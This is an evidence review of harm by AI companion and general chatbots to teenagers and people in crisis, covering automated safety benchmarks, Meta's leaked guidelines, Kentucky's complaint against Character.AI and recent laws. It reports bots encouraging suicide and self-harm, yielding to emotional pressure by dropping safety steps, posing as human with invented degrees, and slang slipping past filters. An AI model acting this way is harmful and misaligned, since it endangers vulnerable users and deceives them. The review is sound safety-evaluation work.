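Automated tests can hold more of the conversation constant. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. It held 960 conversations with deployed chatbots, each 20 turns long. A second model flagged harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as agreeing with a harmful belief or taking the place of professional care. The table shows how many conversations contained at least five flags.

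| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of character. The best friend did slightly better than the therapist on this measure, though with 120 conversations for each character, the difference could be chance. If a friend's voice were the main problem, the best friend should have done clearly worse.

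However, when the simulated user went from thinking about suicide to planning it, the average number of flags per conversation rose more for the friend (from 10.6 to 21.2) than for the therapist (from 12.2 to 17.9). Playing a friend may therefore make a bot more dangerous when the user is most at risk. But a friend differs from a therapist in more than voice, so voice may not explain the difference. The users also ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow, so the result is not specific to teenagers.

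Grok did about as badly as the companion apps even though it wasn't playing a companion, so the underlying model and the company's safety training probably matter more than the character. Six experts approved the definitions of the flags, but their approval doesn't show that the model used to flag the conversations applied those definitions correctly to each one.

General chatbots also fail teenagers. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 of them and teenagers aged 13 to 17, using cases written by clinicians. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria. They failed 54% of the time on emotional dependence, a fault one might expect mainly in companion bots.

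The 43.3% failure rate is higher than the rate in a typical conversation because each case had about nine versions, in which the teenager behaved differently, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version. Within single conversations, the rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted an offer of help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. Clinicians judged the simulated teenagers mostly realistic, but no real teenagers checked them.

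### Meta's guidelines and the court filings

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to write. It allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, as well as statements that demeaned people because of characteristics such as race. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples about children were erroneous, and removed them.

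The guidelines are good evidence of what Meta permitted, but not of how often its bots did these things. They covered Meta's general assistant as well as its characters, so the permission did not depend on a bot sounding young.

Court filings are weaker evidence because they contain one side's selection of conversations. Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint against Character.AI in January 2026 with many details blacked out, then filed an unredacted version in October. The unredacted complaint alleges that in 2025 the company's bots encouraged some users to harm, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

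According to one allegation, a user told the company's help centre in March 2025 that a bot had written "Bro I don't care", mocked the user as a mentally ill "kid" and urged suicide. The slang "bro" makes the bot sound like a cruel classmate, but the message would be no less dangerous in formal English. The bot's creator may also have designed it to be hostile. Horwitz reports that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the filing does not give every user's age, though it alleges that some were children.

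Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, but has said it prioritises users' safety. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after one of Character.AI's bots allegedly encouraged him to. Because of the settlement, no court will rule on that allegation. Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024, denies any part in developing its products. Eight states are also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

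### Causes other than the voice

Companies earn more when people keep chatting, and some of the recorded harm seems to result from this. When the adults working for ParentsTogether Action took breaks, many bots, including the one that played a 34-year-old art teacher, sent messages asking them to come back. Unsafe characters may also attract more users. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) put 5,000 provocative questions to characters on 16 platforms. On eight of the platforms, the most popular characters gave significantly more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones.

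Chatbots also tend to give in to the user. In Mock and colleagues' test, the teenager sometimes accepted a chatbot's refusal and sometimes put emotional pressure on it. Pressure raised failures by 11.8 percentage points on diagnosing mental illness and by 11.9 on helping with substance misuse. Some models' written reasoning showed that they left out a safety step because the teenager had already turned down help. A peer might give in for the same reason, but these chatbots had no instruction to act as peers.

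Much of the worst material is due more directly to sexualised characters than to slang. Wei and colleagues found that characters permitted to produce adult content were less safe overall on every platform that labelled them, even after leaving out questions about adult content for those characters. Characters not permitted to produce adult content still failed 46% of the questions about it. Across the 16 platforms, 65.1% of answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for general models. Wei and colleagues suggest that training models to stay in character and talk more freely may weaken their safeguards.

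Choosing a milder character does not eliminate harmful replies. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) deliberately chose two neutral Character.AI companions over openly toxic ones. Harm was most concentrated in replies to messages expressing a risky intention, and 60.3% of those replies were harmful.

Weak age checks let children reach characters meant for adults. ParentsTogether Action found in August 2025 that Character.AI did not verify anyone's age. One of the children the group invented for its research was 12, below the platform's minimum age, and used an account registered to a 13-year-old. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reports that age limits and Character.AI's protections for teenagers were easy to get around.

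### Slang and safety filters

A youthful voice would most plausibly add harm by getting past a filter. A filter trained on standard English may block "Lie to your parents and come to my house" but allow "nah just tell ur mum ur at maya's n pull up". It could also miss a teenager's cry for help. Classifiers make the opposite error with African American English (AAE), flagging harmless text as abusive.

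Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on 100 recent expressions used by people born since 2010. The models often missed harassment and manipulation in these expressions. Those models are now old, and slang changes so quickly that any such list soon goes out of date.

The newer evidence is less clear. In a study by Mock and colleagues, simulated teenagers wrote in texting shorthand, and the chatbots failed to respond properly to 52% of indirect signs of suicide risk. The study had no standard English version, so the slang may have had nothing to do with the failures. The models' reasoning suggests another explanation, that they misjudged the importance of signs they had noticed. At the start of a conversation, the reasoning mentioned the warning sign without treating it as a risk 30% of the time and overlooked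 it only 1% of the time.

Keyword filters have simpler faults. When the bot playing an autism therapist asked a supposed 13-year-old her age, Character.AI blocked her from typing "13", yet the bot went on to praise her dangerous plan. Kieserman and colleagues found that the platform stopped creators from entering slurs but hosted a character whose description called it a paedophile. The character was still there several months after they reported it.

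### Evidence about age and friendliness

The widest comparison of characters by age comes from Wei and colleagues' data. Child characters' rate of unsafe answers was about 10 percentage points below the average for their platform, and the rates for characters of other ages hardly differed. Occupation made a much larger difference than age, with villains and gang members among the least safe characters, while race made almost no difference.

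Child characters scored better in the test, which does not support the idea that young characters are more dangerous. But they are always barred from adult content, which may explain the better score. A character's stated age is also a poor measure of its voice, since a 300-year-old vampire can talk like a teenager. And the test used isolated questions, while much of the harm in companion chats develops over a long conversation.

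Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a chatbot's voice alone. They showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short conversations in which a chatbot advised a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was friendly and made promises such as "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it was supportive but informational, and said that AI has no feelings. Both chatbots encouraged the student to talk to the group. The participants rated the chatbots from 1 to 5.

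| Quality | Friendly style | Informational style |
|---|---|---|
| Seems human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Friendly language made young people feel closer to the chatbot, even though they had only read someone else's conversation with it. The gap in average helpfulness ratings is larger than the gap in trust, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the friendly chatbot and the other one seemed about equally helpful. The young people who preferred the friendly chatbot also had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other one or liked both.

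Both conversations gave good advice, so the experiment measured appeal, not harm. If bad advice is more persuasive from a trusted friend, the same style could make a dangerous reply worse, but this is an inference. The friendly chatbot also didn't sound particularly young. It used no slang, and a kind adult could have written most of its lines. The experiment is evidence about the effects of warmth and promises, which a company could remove from a teenage character without changing its vocabulary.

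### Limits on companion characters

Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried and failed to reproduce the behaviour described in the Kentucky complaint. That is mildly encouraging, but one journalist would easily miss an uncommon fault. If one conversation in 50 went badly, a person who tried ten would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

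The restrictions may not last, because Character.AI is in bankruptcy proceedings. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their concern that the restrictions are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

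OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for under-18s in September 2025, with stricter rules on flirting and on discussing self-harm. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) describes several changes by chatbot companies, including OpenAI's introduction of monitoring by parents or guardians. Mock and colleagues tested a prompt based on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s. The prompt identified the user as a teenager and instructed each chatbot to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence.

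The prompt, which told the chatbot how to behave towards teenagers, reduced failures overall from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures on romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%, and on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, though many of the improved replies only partly met the criterion. Failures on indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%. Such instructions seem to work better for conduct they explicitly forbid than for noticing danger. The prompt only approximated what OpenAI uses.

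Lawmakers have mostly regulated whether a companion may pass as human, not how young it may sound. Passing as human is a real problem. Several Character.AI bots assured the supposed children that they were real people, and the one playing an autism therapist invented a degree. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after that, that the user is not talking to a human. A California law passed in October 2025 requires similar reminders every three hours for users the company knows to be minors, along with measures against sexually explicit content.

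A bot can obey these rules and still talk like a 16-year-old best friend. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that seemed less human said only once, in its first reply, that it had no feelings, but its tone was impersonal throughout. A teenager who chats for an hour after school would see New York's notice once, at the start, and the rest of the messages would come from a character who claims to care.
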